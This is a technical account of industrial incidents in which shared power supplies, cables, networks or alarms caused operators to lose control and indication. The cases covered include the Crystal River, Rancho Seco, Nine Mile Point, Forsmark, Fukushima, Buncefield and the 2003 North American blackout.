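- The signal for average coolant temperature dropped to 570°F. The ICS withdrew control rods to raise it, and reactor power reached 103 percent.
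- The signals for coolant flow and for the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor also failed low, so the ICS reduced feedwater to almost nothing.
- The steam pressure signal failed high, so the turbine valves opened slightly and drew off more steam.

The ICS was therefore increasing the reactor's heat output while shutting off the water needed to remove that heat. Separate controllers might not have prevented this, because they could have received the same false signals.

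The operators saw the coolant pressure falling. When the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge gave a high-level alarm, they knew the valve was open. They closed a second valve in the same line about two and a half minutes after the power failed. Less than a minute later, low pressure automatically started emergency injection at about 1,100 gallons per minute.

With about 70 percent of the NNI inoperable or inaccurate, the operators left the injection running. The water filled the pressurizer and a safety valve opened. About 43,000 gallons of coolant spilled into the containment building through the ruptured collecting tank. Survey teams found no radiation above background outside the plant.

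The NRC judged that the operators had been right to continue injecting water, because they did not have enough information to justify stopping. Too little injection could have uncovered the fuel, a far worse outcome than the flooded containment floor and long cleanup that came with too much. To stop safely, the operators needed to know that the coolant was well below boiling and that the steam generators were removing heat. Around 2:30 p.m. the coolant was within 8°F of boiling, and some may have boiled locally in the core. If a false reading had led the crew to stop the pumps, they could have cut off the water when the core most needed it.

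The most useful readings still available came from thermocouples, which are temperature sensors, at the top of the core. At 2:33 p.m. the hottest one read 560°F, about 100°F below the coolant's boiling point at its pressure of 2,353 psi. However, one of the steam generators had already boiled dry. Its low pressure had set off a system designed for broken steam pipes, which shut off its feedwater. At 2:36 p.m. the plant computer fell behind under the volume of data and supplied nothing new until its printout caught up.

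A first attempt to restore the NNI supply failed at 2:35 p.m. Nine minutes later the staff removed the monitor module, which let them close the breakers again. The short circuit then cleared itself by burning through the metal foil on a circuit card. Power had been off for about 21 minutes. Because the fault was on the load side, a second source would not have helped while the short remained.

Once the instruments were working again, the operators could confirm that coolant was circulating through the steam generators without the main pumps, driven only by differences in temperature. They cut the injection to about 250 gallons per minute at 2:52 p.m. and stopped it an hour later.

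### Two brief losses in March 1984

The partial loss of instrument power at Rancho Seco on March 19, 1984, which the crew mistook for a complete one, began with a problem in a backup inverter. The plant's owner believed that debris and fire from the generator explosion had caused ground faults on the inverter's battery supply and lowered its voltage. While the staff were restoring the inverter, one of the 24-volt buses in NNI-X also lost power, apparently because a low-voltage trip setting had drifted. During the four minutes without power, a valve that releases steam to the atmosphere opened. The operators noticed and closed it from the control room.

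The second loss came about three hours after the explosion, while the staff were still looking for the fault. Someone tripped the breaker from the normal inverter by hand. The transfer switch did not move the load to the backup inverter, whose voltage was still too low, and NNI-X lost its alternating-current power for about five minutes. The worked example's failure rate of one in 20 transfers to a backup would have been far too low here, because the backup had been unfit for use since the explosion.

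The NRC staff thought plants had become significantly better at handling such failures since Bulletin 79-27. The owner planned to correct the drawings and the plaques on the NNI cabinets, and to expand the training manual's description of the power supplies.

### Rancho Seco, December 1985

On December 26, 1985, the ICS at Rancho Seco lost power while the NNI kept it, the reverse of the light-bulb event. The plant was at 76 percent power shortly before 4:14 a.m., when an alarm labeled "ICS or Fan Power Failure" sounded along with several others.

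Without power, the ICS slowed the main feedwater pumps to their minimum speed, which was too slow to push water into the steam generators. The coolant heated up, and the reactor shut down on high pressure 16 seconds after the power failed. The plant then cooled too quickly because several valves were half open, which was far too much for a reactor that had shut down. The auxiliary pumps sent more than 1,000 gallons per minute into each steam generator through some of these valves, while others let steam out to the condenser and the atmosphere.

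The operators understood within about two minutes that they had lost ICS power and could not move these valves from the control room. They sent colleagues to close eight valves by hand at four locations, some outdoors in cold, dark and fog. A shutdown panel outside the control room could have closed six of the eight, the steam valves, more quickly and without ICS power. The operators overlooked it, having practiced using it only for a control room fire.

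Shutting off the steam took about nine minutes. The auxiliary feedwater was harder to stop. One operator closed a valve, but the visible length of its stem made the operator think it was still partly open, so the operator forced it with a wrench. The mechanism broke and the valve sprang open. The isolation valve behind it would not move because its bearings had rusted for lack of grease. The steam generator on that line overfilled, and water ran into the steam pipes for about seven minutes.

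Most indications were still correct, but the main feedwater flow recorder, which ran on ICS power, stopped near mid-scale. It showed about 3 million pounds per hour when the true flow was zero. The operators believed it and shut down the main feedwater pumps, which made little difference because those pumps were delivering no water. Separate flow meters on another power supply were still accurate. A few minutes later, other pumps pushed water through the idle main pumps for about two minutes, apparently without the operators noticing. The recorder could not have alerted them because it was already showing a substantial flow.

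Strip charts correctly showed the crew that the steam generator was overfilling, and the procedure called for shutting off the auxiliary pumps if the valves could not stop the overfilling. The shift supervisor decided to wait because the operators feared the pumps might not restart when needed. The NRC team found that the crew then did not watch the levels closely enough to know when waiting was no longer safe.

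The plant cooled by 180°F in 26 minutes, including more than 100°F in the first seven. At the worst point, the coolant pressure was about 800 psi above the limit that Babcock and Wilcox recommended to protect a cold reactor vessel, though it stayed within the plant's technical specifications. The operators also destroyed a pump that normally tops up the coolant. They forgot that one of its two supply valves was already shut and closed the other. Some radioactive gas escaped through the damaged pump. Using cautious assumptions, the plant's radiation protection manager estimated a very small whole-body dose of 0.2 millirem at the site boundary.

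### The two switches

Two 120-volt buses powered the ICS. Each bus fed a pair of 24-volt supplies through its own switch, S1 or S2. The owner had added the second 120-volt source in 1975 after several power failures, but both switches took their trip signal from the same monitor. When the monitor tripped that morning, both switches moved to OFF, and the ICS lost power from both sources.

The alarm was a poor indication of a complete loss of ICS power because it also sounded when one redundant supply or a cooling fan failed, and neither of those failures needed immediate action. The written instructions for the alarm covered the transfer between the two buses and the fan, but did not mention the switches.

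A technician soon reported that all four 24-volt supplies were dead, although the 120-volt bus feeding the cabinet was live. This suggested a problem with the switches, since little else lay between the bus and the supplies. Over the next 20 minutes the shift supervisor, the senior control room operator and the shift's technical adviser inspected the cabinets. The switches were clearly marked, and some operators later said they had looked at them, but nobody recognized that they were off.

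The NRC team attributed this mainly to training. The operators had learned a good deal about how the ICS normally worked but had never practiced a complete loss of its power. Simplified wiring diagrams hung on the NNI cabinets, to which the light-bulb event had drawn attention, but not on the ICS cabinets. A second shift supervisor, who had been outside helping to shut off the steam, returned at 4:40 a.m. and saw that both switches were off. After checking with the technical adviser, he turned them back on.

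The ICS then signaled several valves to open fully, which the operators did not expect. They quickly closed the valves from the control room, including the broken one. The power failed again at 6:14 a.m. The equipment was no better than it had been two hours earlier, but the operators now knew where to look and reset the switches immediately.

Investigators concluded that the most probable cause was a bad factory crimp on the wire between the plus 24-volt bus and the monitor. The monitor drew its operating current and measured the bus voltage through the same connection, so resistance in the crimp lowered the measured voltage, by about 1 volt in tests, even when the bus voltage was normal. The monitor should have tripped at 22.0 volts, but it tripped at 22.5, and between 22.5 and 22.8 it tripped and reset erratically. The switches should have waited half a second before opening, so that they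 would stay closed during brief voltage dips, but they opened in less than 0.15 seconds.

The team was not certain of this explanation. Bench tests found a second, intermittent fault in the monitor, but that fault seemed to stop the module from tripping, which was the opposite of what had happened. Nobody had yet analyzed the circuit well enough to show how the two faults might interact.

### The four events compared

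| Event | Shared component | Control lost | Indication lost | Duration | How power returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | NNI-Y power supply | ICS cut feedwater on false signals | About two thirds of NNI signals affected | About 70 minutes | Staff restored the NNI-Y supply |
| Oconee 3, November 1979 | Inverter feeding the ICS and one NNI channel | ICS lost power; valves moved to unpowered positions | Nearly all coolant readings and most on the steam side | About 3 minutes | Operator switched to another source by hand |
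| Crystal River 3, February 1980 | NNI-X power supply | ICS cut feedwater on false signals; relief valve opened | About 70 percent of NNI inoperable or inaccurate | About 21 minutes | Staff removed the monitor and closed the breakers |
| Rancho Seco, December 1985 | ICS power-supply monitor | ICS lost power; valves half open and beyond remote control | Feedwater flow recorders and one frequency meter | 26 minutes | Supervisor turned two switches back on |

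How badly each event went depended on more than the loss of indication. At Oconee the operators lost nearly all their coolant readings, but only for about three minutes. At Rancho Seco in December 1985 the operators lost very little indication, yet the plant cooled faster on average than it had in 1978. Better displays would have helped most at Rancho Seco in 1978 and at Crystal River, where the operators kept pumping water because they could not tell whether it was safe to stop. In 1985 the Rancho Seco operators could see that the plant was cooling too fast, and they needed another way to close the valves more than they needed better displays.

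The outages also lasted much longer than the repairs took. In 1985 the repair only required turning two switches, but finding them took most of the 26 minutes. A backup supply reduces the number of outages but does little to shorten one whose cause the operators cannot find.

### How far the investigations can be trusted

Investigations like these are good at finding particular dependencies. After the 1985 event, staff at Rancho Seco switched the ICS power off and on while video cameras filmed the control room. They discovered that the ICS also powered a control station for auxiliary steam, and that a meter labeled "generator frequency" displayed an internal ICS signal. The plant's drawings showed both connections and the one to the flow recorder, but the operators had not known about any of the three.

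The same tests did not establish how the ICS behaves when power returns. The operators had reported that the valves received signals to open fully. In the tests, some valves received that signal and others received a signal to close, and several other ICS signals changed again within seconds. The NRC team could not fully explain the difference.

It is even harder to say how much of the harm came from the shared supply. In 1985, a broken valve, a rusted valve and the decision to leave the pumps running all made the overcooling worse. The reactor was also producing little decay heat because it had restarted only two days earlier after an outage, which added to the overcooling. But twelve operators were on duty, five more than the rules required, so the crew could work on several valves at once. Investigators can identify these factors, but they cannot rerun the event without one of them to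 see how much it mattered.

Four events are also weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because the NRC looked closely at these after they had gone badly, while a failure that operators corrected at once would have attracted less attention. The results from one plant also don't fully apply to another. Oconee had an earlier version of the ICS than Rancho Seco, with a different power layout and different manual control after a power loss. A plant with separate controllers might keep more of its automatic control when a fuse blows, but its operators would be no better informed if all their meters ran on the same bus.

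## Reactor incidents involving batteries, cables and data networks

At the Babcock and Wilcox plants, control and monitoring failed together because they drew power from the same source. They can also fail together when their power supplies are separate but identical, when their cables run side by side, or when a flood reaches the building that houses both. Four incidents at other reactors show these failures. In a fifth, an overloaded data network stopped important controllers, but the operators could still tell what had happened and shut the reactor down.

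### Five power supplies at Nine Mile Point, 1991

At 5:48 a.m. on August 13, 1991, a main transformer at Nine Mile Point Unit 2, in New York State, short-circuited to ground. The generator, turbine and reactor all shut down automatically. The voltage on phase B, one of the plant's three electrical phases, fell to roughly half its normal value for about 200 milliseconds, then recovered.

The dip shut down five uninterruptible power supplies, which are meant to keep sensitive equipment running through such dips. According to the NRC (1991), the plant lost its control room alarms, the display of control rod positions, several computers and the feedwater control system. It also lost some recorders, the radio and paging systems, and part of the lighting.

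Each cabinet converts incoming alternating current to direct current and back again. A large station battery connects to the direct-current stage, so the output continues if the incoming power stops. The cabinet also has a bypass, called the maintenance supply, which can feed the equipment directly. A small circuit called the control logic chooses between the converters' output and the bypass. That morning the main converters and the station battery could have powered the equipment, but the control logic lost its own power.

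The logic normally ran on phase B of the maintenance supply, at 120 volts. If that supply failed, a relay was supposed to switch the logic to the cabinet's own output. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1991) describes tests in which the relay released only when the voltage fell to about 45 volts. *Investigation of Shutdown of UPS Systems* (1991), by the manufacturer, Exide Electronics, put the logic's minimum at roughly 80 volts. A drop to half voltage, or 60 volts, would therefore stop the logic without making the relay switch.

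Small batteries inside each cabinet should have powered the logic during the gap, but after more than six years in service they measured 0.6 volts instead of 18. The logic needed battery power for only a fifth of a second, and the NRC (1992) calculated from the battery maker's data that healthy batteries could have supplied it for more than ten minutes.

When the logic lost power, it opened the cabinet's breakers. The bypass could not take over because the cabinet accepts it only when the bypass voltage is within 10 percent of the inverter's output, and the same dip had affected the bypass. Phase B recovered almost at once, but the breakers stayed open until someone closed them by hand.

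The plant's owner, Niagara Mohawk, reproduced the failure afterward:

| Disturbance on the maintenance supply | With working batteries | With dead batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden complete loss | Relay switched; cabinet kept running | Relay switched; cabinet kept running |
| Drop to about half voltage | Cabinet kept running | Cabinet shut down |

A complete power failure would have done less harm than the partial one. The relay's designers had planned for a lost supply but not for one that was too weak. The engineers who expected a failed reactor-shutdown supply to drop to zero volts had made a similar mistake.

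Exide held the dead batteries "solely responsible" and blamed Niagara Mohawk's maintenance. The tests only partly support that claim. Working batteries would have prevented the shutdown, but so would different wiring. The NRC found that the logic would have kept its power if it had normally run on the cabinet's own output, with the maintenance supply as the backup. Exide had recognized by 1985 that this change was important and built its new units that way, but did not specifically tell Niagara Mohawk.

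The maintenance advice was also poor. Taylor (1992), in *Staff Actions Resulting from the Investigation of the August 13, 1991, Incident*, an NRC memo, noted that the manual was unclear about what the batteries were for. The manual recommended replacing them every four years, which was too long given the heat inside the cabinets. In the data the NRC reviewed, battery life was about five years at 30°C, but only about one year at 50°C with a higher charging voltage.

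None of the ten indicator lights that should have shown why the cabinets tripped had come on, so the investigators had to rely on tests and on ruling out other causes. The NRC staff called low voltage in the logic the "most likely" trigger.

#### Why the safety-related instruments survived

Two other supplies, which powered the instruments and controls of the emergency cooling systems, kept working. Both were safety-related, meaning that the plant's safety case depended on them. Their control logic ran on direct current through its own converter, so it did not depend on phase B. Niagara Mohawk's *Safety Assessment Report of 8/13/91 Site Area Emergency Event* (1991) adds that two 115-kilovolt feeds kept the safety-related buses energized throughout.

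The wiring of the logic was probably the more important reason. Three ordinary supplies with the same direct-current arrangement also survived. Two of them fed the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down if it loses power. The five supplies that failed were identical, so they suffered a common-cause failure even though they were in separate cabinets and fed different equipment.

In response to the NRC's Bulletin 79-27, Niagara Mohawk had shown that operators could shut the plant down after losing any one electrical bus. That analysis became less reassuring on August 13, when the operators lost the output of five power supplies at once.

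#### What the operators could not confirm

The operators had good evidence that the reactor was shut down. Some recorders had frozen and still showed 100 percent power, but meters on the back panels of the control room showed that power had collapsed. *Preliminary ASP Analysis of Recent Nine Mile Point 2 Event* (Mays, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 1991) lists other signs the operators used: the pilot lights on the shutdown circuits were out, the tank that collects water displaced by the moving rods was full, and the neutron count was falling.

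However, the operators could not confirm that every control rod had gone in. The emergency procedures therefore required them to treat the event as a possible failure to shut down, which limited how they could control water level and pressure. The loss of feedwater had lowered the water level, and they restored it with a pump driven by steam from the reactor. This pump and the plant's other steam loads lowered the pressure so far that a condensate booster pump began injecting water unintentionally.

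Power returned 34 minutes after the shutdown, when staff closed the bypass breakers by hand. They had no written procedure for this, and the control room had no list of what each supply powered. They had also never trained for the loss of all their alarms. When the rod display came back, it showed six rods not fully inserted, but these had traveled slightly past their normal resting position. They settled into place after the operators reset the shutdown system.

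Mays's preliminary estimate of the chance that such an event would go on to damage the core was 1.4 in 100,000. It did not include mistakes that operators might make because they had lost information. Any estimate of those mistakes would be uncertain, but they are one of the main reasons to worry about this kind of failure.

Before restarting the reactor, Niagara Mohawk rewired the five power supplies, replaced their batteries and listed the equipment on each one. It also scheduled annual battery replacements and trained operators to restart a failed supply. Taylor asked NRC staff to consider whether other plants had the same weakness. Rod-position displays at boiling water reactors typically ran on a single power source. Losing that source could shut down the reactor and hide the rod positions.

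### A voltage surge at Forsmark, 2006

At Forsmark Unit 1 in Sweden, a grid disturbance disabled power supplies in the emergency power system. The unit had four emergency trains, each with its own battery, uninterruptible power supply and diesel generator. Each train could carry half the required load, so two were enough.

On July 25, 2006, someone opened a disconnector in the 400-kilovolt switchyard while it was carrying full load, causing a short circuit. According to the official event summary, reproduced by the Laka Foundation, the voltage at the generators fell to about 50 percent of normal. When the unit then disconnected from the grid, the generators' voltage regulation was still raising the voltage, which overshot to about 120 percent. That surge tripped two of the four inverters.

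Each inverter could have run on its battery if the converter that normally fed it had shut off during the surge. According to the European Nuclear Society, however, internal protection disconnected the inverter first in two trains. The batteries remained charged but could not supply the alternating-current equipment.

About 30 seconds later, the plant also lost the power it was generating for itself. Two diesel generators supplied their trains, but the other two did not, because their control equipment needed power from the failed inverters. Published accounts differ on whether those two diesels failed to start or started but failed to connect, and NS Energy gives both versions. Either way, two of the four 500-volt divisions had no power for about 22 minutes, until operators manually connected them to an off-site supply.

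A second error made automatic recovery less likely. Installers had connected the generators' low-frequency protection with its phases in the wrong order, so it did not open the breakers in time. If the breakers had opened in time, a 70-kilovolt supply would have taken over.

The control room lost some of its instruments during the same period. The reactor had shut down with all its rods in, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that there was a problem with the rod position indicators, as there had been at Nine Mile Point. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, says that display units and automatic controllers failed and that for more than 20 minutes the crew did not have the reactor fully under control. This fairly describes the operators' difficulty, because the failure that reduced their emergency power also disabled some of their displays, though it may make the reactor's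 physical state sound worse than it was, since two emergency trains kept working.

The two surviving trains had faced the same disturbance. In its *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), KTH, Stockholm's technical university, judged that the manufacturer had not fully explained why the other two supplies failed. Without that explanation, nobody could be confident that a slightly different surge would also have left two trains working.

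Sweden's nuclear regulator set conditions before Forsmark 1 and 2 could restart. As Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange, relayed them, they included:

- making the battery-backed network more resistant to voltage surges;
- securing the electricity supply from the diesel generators;
- keeping the control room displays working when power fails;
- making the site's gas turbine controllable from the control room.

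The third condition dealt directly with the operators' loss of information. A more reliable diesel connection would have helped the emergency equipment, but the crew would still have had trouble with the displays.

Some of the weaknesses were specific to Forsmark, but an international task group traced several others to common assumptions and standards for protecting safety equipment against abnormal voltage (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction*, 2009). A plant could follow those standards and still have the same vulnerability in all four trains.

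### The cable fire at Browns Ferry, 1975

Separate power supplies also offer little protection if their cables run through the same opening in a wall. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had a cable spreading room beneath the control room that its first two reactors shared. Cables ran from there to equipment across the plant.

On March 22, 1975, workers were resealing a hole in the wall between the cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building after adding cables. They held a candle near the temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) explains that the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the cable-room side. The draft therefore carried the fire through the wall, away from the people trying to put it out.

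The fire spread only a few feet in the cable room, but on the other side of the wall it damaged many more cables before anyone noticed it. A summary from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes substantial damage to power, control and instrumentation wiring. The circuits that operated equipment and those that reported on it both ran through the burning area.

Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a Union of Concerned Scientists post, that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Backup systems were of little use because the fire had damaged their cables too. The NRC later described this spatial coupling in its review of systems interactions.

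Operators still had ways to cool the reactors. At Unit 1, they remotely opened relief valves to reduce the pressure, because a condensate booster pump cannot force water into a reactor at full pressure. They then supplied water with that pump, which normally helps feed the reactor during power operation, and with the control rod drive pumps. Unit 2 kept its steam-driven cooling pump for the first hour and later used its normal shutdown cooling.

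Mostly ordinary plant equipment saved Unit 1. The emergency systems had higher safety status, but that did not help once the fire had burned their cables. An operator who knew only the emergency systems might have concluded that no cooling was left.

The NRC's first response concentrated on work practices in operating plants. It told owners to review how they controlled flammable materials and ignition sources, and to consider posting someone during work involving them whose only job was to watch for danger, including on the far side of a wall. It also told owners to review their emergency procedures for alternative ways to shut down and cool a reactor. Those procedures had to include the minimum information operators would need to use the alternatives.

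Physical separation took longer. The NRC's special review group wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident when the agency licensed the plant. The group favored a balanced approach suited to each plant's design over making every change at every plant.

Fire rules that took effect in 1981 required owners to protect at least one set of the equipment and cables needed for safe shutdown. Where redundant cables shared an area, owners could use a barrier rated to resist fire for three hours. Alternatively, they could install fire detectors and automatic suppression, and either keep 20 feet between the cables free of combustible material or use a one-hour barrier.

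Applying such rules to existing plants was difficult. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which opposes nuclear power, argued that a 2007 NRC letter showed significant noncompliance with the 1981 rules at Browns Ferry itself.

### Flooding at Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the shared weakness was the low elevation of the electrical equipment. The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the site off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the buildings that housed most of the diesels and switchgear, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power.

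Of the three reactors that had been running, Units 1 and 2 also lost direct current because the water reached their batteries or distribution panels. Their shared control room lost its lights and nearly all its readings. Unit 3 kept its batteries, which were slightly higher in its building.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that turns steam from the reactor back into water without a pump. Operators had been switching it on and off to avoid cooling the reactor too fast, and it was off when the tsunami struck. The loss of direct current cut power to the circuit that detected broken pipes, which was designed to respond by closing the condenser's valves, as it would for a real leak. The same loss put out the lights that showed the valve positions. For hours, people managing the emergency believed the condenser was working when it was providing little or no cooling.

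Unit 2 also lost direct current, but its steam-driven cooling pump, which operators had restarted only minutes earlier, kept running for nearly three days without normal control power. At first, the operators could not tell whether it was running. As at the Babcock and Wilcox plants, a loss of power could leave equipment in a helpful or a harmful state, and operators had no direct way of seeing which.

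Staff began recovering readings by bringing batteries from vehicles to the control room. They connected two 12-volt batteries in series to provide the 24 volts the water-level instruments needed. At 9:19 p.m., the Unit 1 gauge came back and showed water 200 millimeters above the top of the fuel. According to later analysis by the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the fuel was already uncovered and damaged by then.

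The gauge measured the water level by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column, a separate pipe that should always be full of water. Heat boiled away some of the water in that pipe, so the difference between the two pressures shrank and the gauge showed a higher level than the real one. Restoring power to the gauge with a vehicle battery could not correct this error, because the pipe was still missing water.

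Unit 3's batteries still supplied direct current, so operators could read the reactor's water level and pressure and control two steam-driven cooling pumps. They switched off less important equipment to make the batteries last. The reactor had cooling for about 35 hours after the tsunami, although its water-level instruments lost power on the evening of March 12.

Early the next morning, operators stopped the second pump because they feared it would break down at low pressure. They expected to open the relief valves and inject water from a smaller pump, but the valves would not open and the batteries were too weak to restart the second pump. Staff collected ten vehicle batteries to supply the 120 volts the valves needed. By the time the pressure fell, around 9 a.m., the reactor had gone more than six hours without cooling water and its core was badly damaged.

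Battery power delayed the accident at Unit 3 but did not prevent it. The batteries supplied the instruments and the controls for the remaining cooling equipment, so as they ran down, operators became less able both to monitor the reactor and to cool it. The extra day would have been more useful if staff had been able to recharge the batteries or bring another pump into use in time.

In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare to cool their reactors if an event cut off all normal alternating-current power. Plant owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where the same event was unlikely to destroy them all, and planned how to recharge the batteries that power essential instruments. Japan's new safety standards of 2013 also required additional power sources and stronger protection against tsunamis.

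### Network traffic at Browns Ferry, 2006

On August 19, 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Browns Ferry Unit 3. These pumps drive water through the core, and a boiling water reactor that loses them at high power can become unstable. The plant's procedures called for an immediate shutdown, which the operators carried out by hand. According to the NRC (2007), the reactor had been at 40 percent power.

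An electronic drive set each pump's speed, and the controllers of both drives had stopped responding. A controller for equipment that purifies water returning to the reactor had also stopped responding. All of these controllers were connected to the same plant computer network, a 10-megabit-per-second Ethernet. The operators turned the drive controllers off and on again, reset them and restarted the drives.

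Investigators blamed excessive network traffic for the incident (NRC, 2007). On a basic Ethernet network, some messages go to every device, and each device must spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. If too many arrive, a controller may respond slowly or freeze. Tests at the site confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to freeze the drive controllers. One device could therefore disable another even if the two had no reason to communicate.

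Investigators could not establish where the traffic had started. The purification controller might have failed and flooded the network, or traffic from elsewhere might have stopped all the controllers. The Register (2007) presented the first explanation as the apparent cause. The NRC was less certain, and the purification controller's vendor said the controller's failure was more likely a result of the traffic. The Register also noted that the network had no connection outside the plant but linked a very large number of devices inside it. Keeping outsiders off a network does not prevent a fault on one device from affecting the rest.

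The NRC did not record exactly which displays kept working, but the operators learned of the pump failure soon enough to follow the procedure, and they could still shut the reactor down. The agency found that only ordinary devices on the network had stopped responding and that no safety-related equipment was lost. The event put the reactor in a potentially unstable condition, but the operators did not spend half an hour unsure whether the rods had gone in.

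The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, disconnected the drive controllers from the network before restarting Unit 3, and did the same at Unit 2. It also developed firewalls to limit traffic to the drive and purification controllers. The NRC warned that the consequences of a similar event would depend on which other devices shared the network.

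## Incidents in fuel storage and power grids

When network traffic froze the pump controllers at Browns Ferry in 2006, the operators noticed in time to shut down the reactor. At an English fuel depot in 2005 and in an Ohio grid control room in 2003, operators did not know that anything had failed because the alarms they relied on could no longer sound. In Poland in December 2025, an attacker destroyed the equipment that grid companies used to monitor and control at least 30 wind and solar farms.

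### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot, north of London, stored fuel that arrived by pipeline. On the evening of December 10, 2005, one pipeline began delivering gasoline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million liters. A gauge measured the fuel level and displayed it on a control room screen. The same gauge drove three alarms, set at successively higher levels. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two agencies that regulate major hazards in England and Wales), the supervisors relied on these alarms to control filling.

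At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm settings, so none of the alarms could sound. Gasoline began spilling from vents in the tank's roof at 5:37 a.m. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic meters an hour until the flow rate increased late in the filling. At 550 cubic meters an hour, the tank would have gained about 1,400 cubic meters, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between the gauge sticking and the spill, while the screen showed no change.

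The spill produced a vapor cloud about 360 meters across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m., which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire lasted five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks.

#### The separate switch

Tank 912 also had an independent high-level switch, set above the highest of the three alarms. It was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The stuck gauge could not affect it, so a fault tree would have shown that an overflow required both devices to fail.

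The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after each test, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. After each test, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it, so testing the switch could disable it.

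Daily operation would not have revealed this, because the switch only had to act when a tank was about to overflow. The gauge's problems, however, were noticeable. It had stuck 14 times since August 31, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. The site's defect log did not record the pattern, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

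The gauge's unreliability and the switch's condition each made the site more dependent on the other device, but managers did not look at the two problems together. They had also tolerated missing protection before. By early April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use, and Motherwell did not fit the new switch until July. Another busy gasoline tank had operated without a switch for at least nine months.

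The gauge and the switch were separate pieces of equipment, but they depended on the same contractor and managers, which an analyst looking only at the wiring would have missed. Even a working switch would have given less protection than it appeared to, because a gauge that sticks about 50 times a year creates many more situations where the switch might be needed.

The supervisors had few other ways to notice the overfilling or stop it. Their one screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They could not see whether the pipeline was running or how fast. The screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. If the switch failed, they could stop the pipeline only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the neighboring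 site.

Comparing the gauge reading with the expected flow could have revealed the fault, since a level reading that stays constant while a tank is filling must be wrong. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the two did not match. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed version could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912.

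The courts later ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

### The North American blackout, 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, supervised its part of the grid with an energy management system. This was a group of programs on several servers that collected readings, raised alarms and adjusted the output of power plants. On August 14, 2003, the alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind the unfinished task until the program's memory buffers overflowed.

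According to *August 14th Blackout*, the report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, some remote consoles in substations stopped between 2:20 and 2:25 p.m. The server that ran the alarm program failed at 2:41 p.m. because the program had stalled, data was waiting to go to the remote consoles, or both. The system automatically moved all of that server's programs to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

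A backup server helps when the fault is in the first machine, such as a broken disk. At FirstEnergy, the fault was in the alarm program, which was still stalled when the system moved it to the backup. If the system had moved only the healthy programs, it might have kept the other functions that failed at 2:54 p.m. Similarly, a second power source does not help with a load-side fault, such as the short circuit at Crystal River in 1980.

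| Function | What happened that afternoon |
|---|---|
| Alarms | Stopped after 2:14 p.m.; restarting the server did not restore them |
| Automatic generation control | Stopped from 2:54 to 3:08 p.m. and from 3:46 to 3:59 p.m. |
| Strip charts driven by the servers | Kept scrolling but repeated the last valid measurement |
| Operators' screens | At times took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of 1 to 3 |
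| Data collection and remote control of the grid | Generally kept working |
| A few charts wired directly to instruments | Kept working, but mostly showed frequency |

Automatic generation control adjusts power plants to match demand and the utility's agreed exchanges with neighboring utilities. FirstEnergy used a backup controller from 3:00 to 3:09 p.m., which covered part of the first gap. The Task Force found no sign that the loss of this function affected the blackout.

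The loss of alarms mattered much more. FirstEnergy's operators could still have called up valid readings and operated equipment remotely, but they would have had to search many screens by hand, and they did not know they needed to. The system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself. At Crystal River, the crew could at least see from the dead instruments that something was wrong. The operators in Ohio received no alarms after the program stalled, just as they would have if the grid had been healthy.

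The computer support staff knew about part of the problem because each failing server automatically paged them. They restarted the primary server at 3:08 p.m., and its diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and first heard that they were missing at 3:42 p.m., almost an hour and a half after the program had stalled.

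The support staff and the operators discussed a cold reboot, which would restart the entire system, but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even fewer functions until the restart finished. Later that day, FirstEnergy and the system's supplier concluded that a cold reboot was the only available way to restore the alarms.

#### Warnings from outside

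The operators also received information that did not depend on the failed servers. At 2:32 p.m. a neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called to say that a high-voltage line between the two companies had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for this and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's own field staff and the organizations that oversaw the regional grid also called. Their correct information looked wrong to the operators, who judged it against their own outdated picture of the grid.

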